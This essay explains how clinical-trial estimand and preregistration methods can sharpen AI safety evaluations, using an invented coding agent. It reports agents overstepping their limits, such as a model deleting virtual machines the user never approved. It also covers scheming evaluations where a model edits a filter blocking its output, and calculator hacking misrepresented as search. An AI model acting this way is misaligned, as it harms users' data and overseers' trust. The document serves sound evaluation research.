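# Fixing the Question, the Inputs and the Analysis Before an AI Safety Evaluation Is Run

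## What safety claims leave unsaid, and what clinical trials do about it

An AI safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system does something harmful, or could, under conditions that the tester chooses. Developers publish the results in model reports, often as a single sentence with a single number in it. "Harmful compliance fell to 4%" is a typical example. Compliance here means that the model gave the user what a harmful request asked for. The sentence sounds like one measurement, but a reader could take it in many ways:

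- The requests may be blunt ones from a public test set, requests that skilled attackers disguised, or a sample of what users really type.
- 4% may be the share of requests that succeeded on a single try, or the share that succeeded at least once in many tries.
- A model that gives way to every request one time in 25 scores 4% on single tries. So does a model that always gives way to one request in 25 and never to the rest.
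- A human expert, a written rule or another AI model may have decided which answers were harmful.
- The tester may have run the bare model, or the finished product with its filters switched on.
- "Fell" needs a starting point, which could be last year's model on the same requests or on different ones.

Even with all of this settled, the developer can still choose how to calculate the rate. In an invented run of 1,000 requests, the model answers 40 fully and 60 in part, refuses 700, and returns an error on 200. The developer can report 4% by dividing 40 by 1,000, 5% by leaving out the errors, or 12.5% by leaving out the errors and counting the partial answers. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The reader cannot tell which one the developer meant to measure, or whether the developer decided before or after seeing the numbers.

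Medical researchers have always faced both problems in their trials, vague questions and choices made too late. They now address the first by writing down the exact quantity they want to estimate, and the second by registering the trial publicly and fixing the analysis plan in advance.

### Estimand, estimator and estimate

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a real trial, such as this one from *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* (Cro, Kahan and colleagues, 2022). Investigators gave either the drug anakinra or a placebo to patients with palmoplantar pustulosis, a disease of the skin on the palms and soles. They scored the severity of the disease at the start and after eight weeks.

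The estimand is the exact quantity the investigators wanted to know. Here it was the average difference that anakinra makes, compared with placebo, to the change in the severity score by week eight. The question concerned patients with a confirmed diagnosis who met the trial's entry criteria, and it covered them whether or not they stopped the drug or took other therapy as well. In symbols:

θ = average of [Y(anakinra) − Y(placebo)]

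Y(anakinra) is the change a patient would show on anakinra, Y(placebo) is the change the same patient would show on placebo, and the average covers all the patients the question is about. Nobody can observe θ directly, because each patient gets only one of the two treatments.

The estimator is the method that computes a value for θ from data the investigators can collect. In this trial it was a regression model that compared the two randomised groups, adjusted for each patient's starting score, and included everyone with at least one follow-up measurement. The estimate is the resulting number, which was −1.65 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.77 to 1.47. That interval includes zero, so the result is consistent with anakinra having no effect.

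Keeping the terms apart matters because each can be wrong independently of the others. A larger sample narrows the interval around whatever quantity the estimator targets, but it does not correct an estimator that targets the wrong quantity.

### The five attributes

The standard instructions for writing an estimand are in ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common technical guidelines. The addendum extends ICH's guideline E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). It lists the attributes of an estimand without numbering them, but ICH (2021) counts five in its training slides.

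| Attribute | What the investigators must settle | In the anakinra trial |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Which conditions they are comparing, and which extra treatments belong to them | Anakinra against placebo, along with any other therapy the patient went on to use |
| Population | Which patients the question is about | Patients with a confirmed diagnosis who meet the entry criteria |
| Variable | What to measure on each patient, and when | Change in severity score from the start to week eight |
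| Intercurrent events | How the question treats events after the start of treatment that change what a measurement means, or prevent it from existing | The week-eight score counts even if the patient stopped the drug or took rescue therapy |
| Population-level summary | How to turn the patients' values into one figure for comparison | Difference between the two means |

Four of these would be familiar to anyone who has planned an experiment, but intercurrent events are the new element. A patient may stop taking the drug, start a rescue medication (an extra treatment for when the first is not working well enough) or die. ICH separates such events from missing data. If a patient stops the drug, the investigators have to decide what their question means for that patient. If a patient leaves the study and nobody records the week-eight score, the question is unchanged, but the statistician has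 to deal with the missing score. ICH describes several strategies for specifying in the question how to handle intercurrent events, such as disregarding the event or counting it as a failure.

The addendum also sets an order of work, in which investigators derive the estimand from the objective before they choose the design and the estimator. They may have to repeat these steps if no reliable estimate is possible, but they should not choose the question to fit the data that are easy to collect.

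All of this is guidance, not law. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition, presents the framework as nonbinding recommendations, in which "should" means recommended but not required.

### Why regulators wanted it

In 2014, ICH's steering committee wrote that badly chosen or unclear estimands cause problems in the design, conduct and analysis of trials, and can make the resulting decisions inconsistent. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) quotes the passage.

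The training slides describe a company that applied for approval of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin based on a trial that measured the change in HbA1c, a marker of blood sugar, over 24 weeks. Some patients began rescue medication during the trial. The company dropped every measurement made after that point and carried the patient's last earlier value forward. An FDA reviewer ran another analysis that used all the outcomes, including those recorded after rescue. ICH treats the two analyses as answering different questions. The company's was meant to estimate the drug's effect if no rescue medication had been available, and the reviewer's was meant to estimate the effect regardless of rescue. The company had never stated its estimand, so the disagreement surfaced only once the data were in.

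The choice can change how good a drug looks. If patients on placebo need rescue medication more often, and that medication works, the placebo group improves too, which narrows the gap between the groups and makes an effective drug look weaker than it would have without rescue. The choice can also make a drug look better than it is. If a drug helps only patients who soon have to stop taking it because of side effects, investigators who discard the data collected after patients stop can report a benefit that no patient keeps.

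Cro and colleagues cite a trial of weekly versus daily insulin with figures for both kinds of question. The estimated difference in HbA1c was −0.18 percentage points if everyone had stuck to the regimen and taken nothing else, and −0.09 regardless of what patients took. Both confidence intervals included zero, so the choice of question did not change the conclusion here, but it doubled the estimated difference. The ICH slides give a starker example involving cancer patients at the end of life. The analysts treated deaths as missing data, so they filled in week-12 outcomes for people who had already died.

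Such cases are common. Cro and colleagues examined 255 randomised trials that six leading medical journals published in 2020. None stated all five attributes, and the reviewers, who were statisticians, could work out the estimand from the reported methods in only 46%. In 24 of the trials some patients died, and in 19 of those the analysis estimated the effect as if nobody had died. Investigators had planned most of these trials before ICH adopted the addendum, so the results are better evidence of the need for the guideline than of how well it works. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* covers 73 trials from late 2023 and early 2024 that randomised whole groups of people, and none described its primary estimand. Most of them tested psychological, behavioural or educational programmes, though, whereas ICH's guidelines are mainly for drug approval.

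Using the word "estimand" does not guarantee a correct definition either. Clark, Wicentowski and colleagues (2025), in *Are estimands being correctly used?*, searched UK applications for ethical review and found 81 that tried to define a primary estimand. In 43% of them, the investigators described the population as the patients they would include in the analysis instead of the patients their question was about. An AI evaluator makes the same mistake by defining the target population as "the prompts that ran without an error".

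### What to fix, and in what order

A precise definition does not help with the second problem, because an investigator can write a precise estimand after looking at the results. Trial investigators deal with this by committing to the main choices early, in a form that outsiders can check.

The first commitment is the primary outcome, the measure investigators name in advance as the test of the study's main question. A trial may measure dozens of things, and some will look good by luck. Naming one beforehand stops the investigators from presenting whichever came out best as the main result.

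Trialists write the primary outcome and its estimand into the protocol, the document that describes the whole study, and then enter the trial in a registry, a public database with a dated, numbered record for each trial. The record shows that the trial exists even if its results are never published, and anyone can later compare the outcomes in the published article with those on file. ClinicalTrials.gov, the best-known registry, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million records, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). The record is useful only if readers can find it and see its date, so CONSORT (2025), a checklist for reports of randomised trials, includes the registry's name, the trial's number and the date of registration. It also covers where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan.

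The statistical analysis plan specifies which data will be analyzed, which estimator will be used, and which results will support which conclusions. ICH's standard is enough detail for a third party to repeat the analysis exactly. The plan also names the sensitivity analyses, which target the same estimand under different assumptions to check whether the result still holds.

Investigators first set the objective, then choose the estimand and primary outcome, and then write the protocol. They should register the trial before the first patient enrols. They may write the analysis plan after the protocol, but must finish it before they see outcomes by treatment group. This delay is acceptable when blinding keeps the people writing the plan from knowing who received which treatment. ICH wants investigators to state in the final report whether they specified each analysis in advance, added it while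 the trial was still blinded, or added it afterwards. Investigators can still change the estimand during the trial, but they should normally do so through a formal protocol amendment, and ICH warns that the change can reduce the trial's credibility.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

These procedures exist because running and analysing a study involves many choices that a reasonable person could make either way, such as when to stop collecting data, which cases to exclude, how to define the outcome and which statistical model to fit. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. Each option may be defensible, but the problem arises when researchers have many options and report only one.

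Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher tests it with a method that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for ten tests and 64% for twenty. Different analyses of the same data overlap, so the chance usually rises by less than this, but it still rises. This can happen to an honest researcher. Someone who tries a second exclusion rule because the first result "looked odd", but would have stopped if it had looked right, has run more than one test without noticing.

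Experiments on AI systems involve further choices. Vaccaro lists the wording of the prompt, the model and its version, the randomness settings, the number of retries, the treatment of refusals and the instructions to a model that acts as judge. The possible combinations multiply, and trying another takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas another round of a human trial means recruiting people. In a demonstration, Vaccaro measured anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data handling. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between models and questions rather than arbitrary choices. Still, a researcher who reported only a selected subset of the results could use genuine data to claim human-like anchoring, no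 anchoring or the reverse.

Researchers who fix their plan early can still explore the data, but the plan separates confirmatory analysis, which tests a claim fixed in advance, from exploratory analysis, which searches the data for new claims. Suppose a developer plans to compare the overall compliance of two models and finds no difference, then notices that compliance with requests about weapons has halved. The drop may well be real, and it is worth testing on fresh requests. But the developer noticed it because it was the largest change among many categories, and the largest of many changes tends to be partly due to chance. If the plan had named weapons requests from the start, the same result would count as confirmatory, because the developer could not have reported a different category instead.

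## Writing the safety question as a quantity to be estimated

A hypothetical company sells a coding agent, an AI model that works on customers' software: it reads files, runs commands and changes code. Occasionally the agent deletes a file, wipes a database or kills a running job that nobody asked it to touch. The company has trained a new version, and its engineers report that "the new version does this less often than the old".

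The company has to decide whether to make the new version the default for customers who let the agent change their files. That decision rules out many readings of the engineers' sentence. The company needs an estimate for the sessions its customers will run with the product they will get, including its confirmation prompts and filters. It also needs to compare the new version with the old one, which customers will keep using if the new one is held back. A different decision would require a different quantity. A researcher choosing between two training methods may want to test the models without any filters. An insurer would want the expected loss per customer, in which one wiped database outweighs a thousand deleted temporary files.

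### Two adaptations of the trial framework

Binette and Reiter define an evaluation as a study that produces a judgement to guide an action or a decision. Their adaptation of the ICH framework therefore starts with the objective and the subject, meaning the model or system under test. The evaluator then writes an estimand in four parts:

- **Scope:** the population of inputs or uses that the result is about.
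- **Data acquisition and handling:** how the evaluator gets the data and deals with problems such as missing or inconsistent labels.
- **Metric:** what the evaluator measures on each item.
- **Aggregation:** how the item scores become one figure.

Only then does the evaluator choose an estimator and a way of calculating its uncertainty.

Binette and Reiter try the scheme on a benchmark of 494 items that test whether language models follow formatting instructions. The metric is pass or fail and the aggregation is a plain average, but the scope is only whatever the items cover. The ranking of two models can flip between the easy and the hard questions. Binette and Reiter suggest describing the population of prompts directly, for example with templates that generate them, so that readers know which tasks the average covers.

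Data acquisition differs from the rest, since ICH has investigators settle the question before they plan how to collect the data. Binette and Reiter think that if data problems lead an evaluator to estimate θ′ instead of the intended θ, the evaluator should declare θ′ as the estimand. Their example is a system that groups patents by inventor. Human annotators prepared the correct answers by starting from the system's own groupings and fixing the mistakes they could see. The resulting score compared the system's groupings with a corrected copy of them rather than measuring accuracy. It was still useful for improving the system, and Binette and Reiter would rather have said so than mention "bias" as a caveat.

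Redefining the estimand to fit the available data is honest, but it can leave the safety question unanswered. If the coding-agent company kept records only of sessions that customers complained about, it could define its estimand as the rate of complaints about deleted files. That definition would be exact, but estimating the rate would no longer answer the question about the release. The company should write down both θ, the quantity it needs for the decision, and θ′, the quantity it can estimate with its test, and then justify the link between them.

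The other adaptation comes from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can be compared at all. They liken some published comparisons to setting two-year survival on one drug against three-year survival on another. Their remedy is a probabilistic threat model with three components, written (s, 𝒟, 𝒞):

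- **s is the success criterion.** It takes a request and a response, and gives 1 if the response counts as the undesirable behaviour and 0 if it does not. It represents the correct verdict, such as an expert would reach by applying the company's policy. Testers rarely have that verdict for every response, so they use a judge, J, as an approximation.
- **𝒟 is the distribution of goals,** the population of harmful requests from which the test prompts are supposed to be a sample.
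- **𝒞 is the conditions,** which include the attacker's resources and information. For instance, attackers may work on the target system directly, or may have to develop their attack on a different model.

A separate aggregation step fixes how the results of individual attempts add up to success on a goal. With one attempt per goal and no disguise on the request, the estimand is

α = P[s(L(P), P) = 1], with P drawn from 𝒟

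where L(P) is the response of system L to request P. In words, α is the probability that a request from the population gets a response that truly counts as harmful.

A definition can be exact and still have no bearing on safety. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a tester could define undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Two judges would agree on every case. Someone therefore also has to argue that the definition captures the harm.

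The table sets both schemes beside the five trial attributes, with the coding agent in the last column.

| Trial attribute | Binette and Reiter | Chouldechova and colleagues | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The subject, named before the estimand and outside it | The target system and its configuration, with the attack method and conditions | New version against old, each as customers get it |
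| Population | Scope | Distribution of goals | Customers' sessions with write access |
| Variable | Metric | Success criterion | Whether the session contains a destructive action nobody approved |
| Intercurrent events | No separate part; some fall under data handling | No separate part | A session that ends early counts as it stood when it ended |
| Population-level summary | Aggregation | Aggregation | Difference between two shares |

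Binette and Reiter leave the treatment outside the estimand, so two evaluators could write identical estimands but test differently equipped systems. They mention intercurrent events only briefly, and their data-handling part combines these events with missing data, while ICH keeps the two separate. The threat model does not cover runs that crash. Such a run produces no harmful response, so it would count as safe unless the testers set a different rule.

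The threat model also assumes an attacker with a harmful goal, but the coding agent's users only want an ordinary job done, and the damage is a side effect. The company can still use the scheme if it reads 𝒟 as a distribution of ordinary tasks and applies s to everything the agent does, including its final answer. The scheme then gives the company a clear distinction between the true criterion and the judge who applies it, which the trial attributes lack.

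### What counts as the treatment

In an AI safety evaluation, the treatment that corresponds to a drug at a certain dose is the model version together with its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, safeguards and token budget (a limit on the fragments of text the model reads and writes). Changing any of these can change the result.

Developers often run a model inside a scaffold, software that calls the model several times and combines the answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. The preregistered study produced 60,112 scored responses. Two of the scaffolds lowered the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts for separate calls and merges the results. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, but this average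 combines changes in opposite directions. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

Gringras traces the effect to the way questions were split, which removed the multiple-choice options from most of the separate calls, so the model was often answering a different question. Gringras therefore attributes the effect to each scaffold as built, including its internal prompts, and not to scaffolding in general. Scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The scaffold will therefore usually matter little, but an evaluator cannot tell in advance which way it will shift a particular model's results.

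The token budget matters because models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they act. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most usage happens there, and its capability evaluations at maximum effort, to find the upper limit. Each choice suits its question, but the low setting would be a poor choice for evaluating a coding agent's safety. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model, used as a coding agent, went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did. OpenAI suspects that the model's persistence at the highest reasoning efforts is part of the reason.

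Safeguards can matter just as much. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The deletions happened most often when users gave the agent full access and ran it without automatic review or a sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits what commands can reach). An evaluator who tests the agent inside a sandbox is testing a different treatment from the one those users had.

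The system card also contains a test close to the invented company's question. It used coding tasks with data and user changes that the agent was supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 0.83. But OpenAI had evaluated and deployed earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, and it dropped these prompts for GPT-5.6. OpenAI does not state whether GPT-5.5 was tested with them. If it was, the 0.05 drop reflects the removal of the prompts as well as the change of model. The comparison would still be useful to customers, who use each model as it is deployed, but a researcher could not use it to isolate the effect of the new training.

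On a stricter measure, which also required the agent to complete the task correctly, both models scored 0.44. Requiring completion matters because an agent that does nothing will never destroy anything. The invented company should likewise report how many tasks each version completes, since otherwise it may conclude that a version is careful when it is only inactive.

### The coding-agent estimand

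The company can now write its question out in full. Among all sessions in which customers give the agent write access during the three months after release, what share would contain at least one destructive action that nobody approved if the new version ran them, and how does that compare with the share if the old version ran them? In symbols:

θ = P[Y(new) = 1] − P[Y(old) = 1]

Y(new) is 1 if the session would contain such an action under the new version, and 0 otherwise. Y(old) is the same for the old version. Each version comes with the system prompt, tools, safeguards and token budget that customers get. The engineers' claim is true if θ is below zero.

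Both terms refer to the same sessions, just as ICH describes an estimand as comparing outcomes in the same patients under different treatments. This matters because customers may trust a better agent with longer and riskier jobs. If the company compared the three months before release with the three months after, it would mix the change in the agent with the change in the jobs, and it might see more damage from an agent that is safer on any given job. That mixture would be useful for forecasting next quarter's total damage, but this company is choosing between two versions for the same customers.

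An AI evaluator can copy a customer's request and code and run both versions on the copies, whereas a trial investigator can never give one patient both treatments from the same starting point. The comparison is exact only at the start, because once the two versions do different things, a real user would reply differently to each.

The words "destructive" and "approved" still need definitions that two reviewers would apply in the same way. In one incident from OpenAI's internal monitoring, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a remote server. The model could not find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. The user had not approved deleting those machines. The company could therefore count an action as approved only if the user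 named the specific file, job or machine, or confirmed the action when the agent asked. It could define a destructive action as one that deletes, overwrites or stops something that existed before the session and that the agent cannot restore.

If the agent tries to wipe a database and a filter stops it, the session should count as 0, because the filter is part of the treatment and the customer loses nothing. A researcher studying the model's own tendencies would count the attempt as 1.

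### What else the sentence could mean

The engineers may have had something else in mind when they said "less often". Suppose the company could run both versions on the same 10,000 sessions, with these invented results:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one unapproved destructive action | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 150 of 10,000 (1.5%) |
| Unapproved destructive actions among all actions | 100 of 200,000 (0.05%) | 180 of 600,000 (0.03%) |
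| Sessions with such an action, among those that reached a risky point | 100 of 200 (50%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |

The first row gives the company's estimand, and θ is +0.5 percentage points, so the claim is false. The second row shows harm per action instead of per session. The new version works for longer and takes three times as many actions, so its harm per action is lower even though its harm per session is higher. The third row covers only sessions that reached a risky point, where the quickest way to finish the job is to destroy something. The new version is half as likely to do damage at such a point, but it gets there three times as often. An engineer could cite the second or third row accurately and in good faith, and the company would still release an agent that harms more of its customers' sessions.

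Developers publish figures like those in the third row. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two tests of destructive behaviour. In the first, the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, under time pressure and with no human to ask, while a second model simulates the results of its commands. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, less than any earlier model in the comparison. For the second test, Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which either Mythos Preview or the older Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, cut each session off just before that moment, and had both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both models' sessions, but the size of the gap differed greatly between the two sets.

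Both tests support the claim that the new model behaves better once it is in a risky situation, but they do not measure how often it gets into one. The 0.3% is also not an estimate of the rate in deployment, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to make a destructive step likely, and real sessions contain long stretches of safe work as well as dangers that no designer thought of.

### Surrogate outcomes

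Before release, no customer has run a session with the new version, so the company cannot observe θ. It has to rely on a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest because it is quicker, cheaper or safer to obtain. Diabetes researchers use HbA1c this way because the eye and kidney damage they want to prevent may take years to appear. A surrogate is useful only if it changes with the real outcome. Checking this requires measuring both and comparing them, which AI evaluators have seldom done.

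Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports one such check. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of developers or users. In May 2024 it built "precursor" evaluations of two skills that scheming seemed to require: reasoning about oneself and tracking what someone else knows. In one task, the model must write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter is blocking the word, and remove it from the filter's list. In December 2024 Apollo published evaluations of scheming itself, in which a model with an assigned goal discovers that its developers or users want something else. The precursor evaluations were supposed to give early warning of scheming. AI companies' safety policies often rely on such warnings, tying new precautions to signs that should appear before a dangerous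 capability does.

Apollo later ran 22 models on both suites, 100 times per evaluation, at three difficulty levels set by how many hints the model got. At each level, it tested a ten-by-ten grid of threshold pairs, looking for pairs that would have worked as an alarm, so that no model scoring below the precursor threshold would score above the scheming threshold. Some pairs missed few models, but many of these were almost trivially true, with scheming thresholds as high as 0.85. Linear regressions of scheming scores on precursor scores also had little predictive power. The easy versions were somewhat useful as predictors, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. Apollo attributes this to the design of the hard tasks, which tended to require one unexpected insight, such as noticing that something is altering the model's own output. Very capable models often missed it and scored zero,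 so they would not have triggered the alarm.

The correlations with general capability suggest a further reason why precursor scores may not predict scheming scores. General capability had a correlation of 0.816 with precursor scores and 0.412 with scheming scores, and the second was not statistically significant. Squared, these correlations mean that general capability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in precursor scores but only about a sixth of the variation in scheming scores. The precursor evaluations mostly measured how capable a model was. As Apollo acknowledges, the scheming evaluations also picked up how inclined it was to scheme, which a test of skill cannot be expected to predict.

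This is modest evidence. Apollo Research calls the study a research note, less rigorous than a paper, and it covers one small set of evaluations. The scheming evaluations are also themselves surrogates for what models do in real use. However, Apollo had the benefit of hindsight and expects that a forecast made at the time would have done worse. It advises measuring the capability of interest directly wherever possible.

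*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares pre-release predictions with real outcomes. The OpenAI team took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the unreleased model write a new one. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and after release the team ran the same grader on real traffic. They compared this simulation with OpenAI's set of "challenging prompts", which it had selected because earlier models had failed on them. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

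Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model. The data did not support this, partly because many of the rates had barely changed. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. A company could rely on such a simulation to detect a large change in a common behaviour, but not to certify that a rare behaviour will stay rare.

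Coding agents are harder to simulate because their commands change things outside the conversation, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the company is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the results of the agent's commands. They then tested whether another model could identify the real session in a pair. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, once the simulator had a copy of the code, the original session, records of past commands and read-only access to network services.

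OpenAI used this method on its own staff's coding sessions before releasing GPT-5.6. The simulation predicted that Sol would more often than GPT-5.5 take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When staff began using the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size, although the absolute rates stayed low. In the overwriting test, Sol had also scored slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on avoidance alone, but the two models had tied on the combined measure.

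Forecasts can be checked in this way only if the measurement stays the same. OpenAI could not fairly validate its published ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much for the numbers to be comparable. The coding-agent company should therefore record its predicted θ before release and keep the same definitions and grader until it has measured the real sessions.

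## Choosing which inputs the claim is about

The coding-agent company defined its population as the sessions that customers will run with write access in the three months after release. Those sessions haven't happened yet, so the company has to test on other sessions, and any set it picks will mix simple jobs, unclear requests and attacks in some proportion. An input distribution is the population of inputs a claim is about, together with the weight given to each kind of input. Changing only the distribution can reverse a comparison between two versions of the agent.

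### Four populations and the decisions they serve

| Population | What the evaluator estimates | A decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The average failure rate over the sessions customers run | Whether to make the new version the default |
| Use by hostile people | How often attackers with stated skills and resources succeed | Whether the safeguards are strong enough, or access needs restricting |
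| The worst case | The highest failure probability of any input in a stated range | Whether to give the agent an irreversible power at all |
| A fixed list of test items | The average over exactly those items | Whether the latest round of training broke something |

Ordinary use means all the inputs the system receives, in the proportions it receives them, including occasional attacks. The company's release decision concerns this population.

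A test of hostile use covers only people who are trying to cause harm, and the result depends on how skilled and persistent they are. Attackers also adapt, so if the company tests the new version with attacks that worked on the old one, the new version may look safer only because nobody has adapted their attacks to it yet.

The worst case is a maximum over inputs, so testers search for it instead of averaging. If they find one request that makes the agent wipe a database every time, they have proved that the worst case is bad, however rare that request is. They learn much less if they find nothing, because someone else may search better.

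A fixed list of inputs takes few resources to run on every new build, and outsiders can repeat the test. In its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology accepts that such tests cannot meet every objective but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

Mistakes arise when someone answers a question about one population with a number from another. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) imagine a team that wants to know how often a search chatbot produces stereotypes in typical use. They warn that the team would probably vastly overestimate the rate if it took its sample from red teaming. OpenAI's figures illustrate how large such gaps can be. On the company's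 deliberately difficult "challenging prompts" about harassment, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers 24.1% of the time. In real use, Williams and colleagues found harassment in 32 of every 100,000 replies. Both figures may be correct, even though the rate on the challenging prompts is about 750 times the rate in real use.

### The overall rate as a weighted sum

If an evaluator sorts inputs into K kinds, the overall failure rate is

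R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

where r is the failure rate within a kind, w is that kind's share of the population, and the shares add up to 1. The rates r belong to the AI system, but the weights w come from whoever defines the population.

Suppose the coding-agent company sorts its sessions into three kinds. In an ordinary session, the customer gives the agent a clear job. In an ambiguous one, the agent could mistake the request for permission to delete something. In a hostile one, somebody is trying to make the agent do damage, for example by planting instructions in a file it will read. With a fresh set of invented figures:

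| Kind of session | Share of use | Old version fails | New version fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Ambiguous | 4.9% | 2% | 1% |
| Hostile | 0.1% | 30% | 10% |
| **Overall, equal weights** | | **10.7%** | **3.7%** |
| **Overall, deployment weights** | | **0.22%** | **0.25%** |

A test set with the same number of sessions of each kind gives every kind a weight of one third:

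- Old: (0.1 + 2 + 30) / 3 = 10.7%
- New: (0.2 + 1 + 10) / 3 = 3.7%

Weighting each kind by its share of real use gives:

- Old: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.049 × 2 + 0.001 × 30 = 0.223%
- New: 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.049 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.249%

The new version would fail slightly more often than the old one in customer use, even though it looks almost three times as safe on the test set. Over a million sessions, it would cause 200 fewer failures in hostile sessions and 490 fewer in ambiguous ones, but 950 more in ordinary ones, a net increase of 260. The test set gives a different result because it weights the three kinds of session equally, so hostile sessions count for a third of the score although they are only a thousandth of actual use.

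The new version may still be the better choice, because a failure in a hostile session may do more damage than an ordinary slip. If it does more than 2.3 times as much damage as any other failure, the new version does less damage in total. The company should then change its metric from failures to damage and report the change, instead of quietly giving hostile sessions more weight than their share. If the company could recognise the kind of session at the start, it could do better than with either version alone by sending ordinary sessions to the old version and all others to the new one, for an overall failure rate of 0.154%.

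### A reversal between two real models

Binette and Reiter found the same kind of flip on the formatting benchmark described earlier. They estimated each question's difficulty from the average performance of a group of language models, then split the questions equally into easy, hard and expert groups. They set the expert group aside because open-source models did very poorly on it. Llama 2 7B did better than Mistral 7B on the easy questions, succeeding on 88% against 80%, but worse on the hard ones, with 36% against 45%. Both are small models from 2023, far behind current ones, and are used here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

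Let e be the share of easy questions in a test that contains only easy and hard ones. The two models tie when

0.88e + 0.36(1 − e) = 0.80e + 0.45(1 − e)

which simplifies to 0.08e = 0.09(1 − e), so e = 9/17, or about 53%. Llama leads if the share of easy questions is higher than that, and Mistral leads if it is lower. With equal groups, Mistral wins by 62.5% to 62%. Each group has about 165 questions, so a benchmark builder who added two dozen easy ones would change the winner.

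Binette and Reiter suggest testing on several narrow populations, such as one format or one level of difficulty at a time. If a single model leads on all of them, it ranks first however the scores are weighted. Otherwise the evaluator has to choose how to combine the scores, which they regard as a subjective choice that should be made openly.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate how large a model's lead on a benchmark must be to guarantee that it also leads on the intended mix of questions. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Let W be the average distance the benchmark's questions would have to move along this scale to match the intended mix. Let L be the most that the gap between two models' scores can change per unit of difficulty. The gap on the benchmark then differs from the gap on the intended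 mix by at most L × W. If L is 40 percentage points and W is 0.1, the difference is at most 4 points, so a model that leads by 6 points on the benchmark also leads on the intended mix, but a 3-point lead could be reversed.

Sun and colleagues estimated difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and found that W was at least 0.1 in 10 of them. However, they measured this distance from an even spread over the difficulty scale, not from records of real use. To apply the bound to a release decision, an evaluator still needs to know the intended mix and estimate L.

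### Claims about the list and claims beyond it

An evaluator who is satisfied with a benchmark's mix of items must still decide whether the claim covers only those items or similar ones too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that the same score can represent. If pᵢ is the chance that a model gets item i right, benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the fixed set of items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the average over the larger population of similar potential items that the benchmark is supposed to represent.

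A claim about the requests on a list and a claim about all requests from the same source may have the same estimate but different uncertainty. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of the 200 harmful requests on a list and always refuses the other 180. Its compliance rate on the list is exactly 10% every time the test is run. A different 200 requests from the same source could give a different rate, and a standard 95% interval for the rate over all such requests runs from about 6% to 14%. Because the model treats each request the same way every time, the tester can narrow that interval only by adding requests, not by repeating the same ones.

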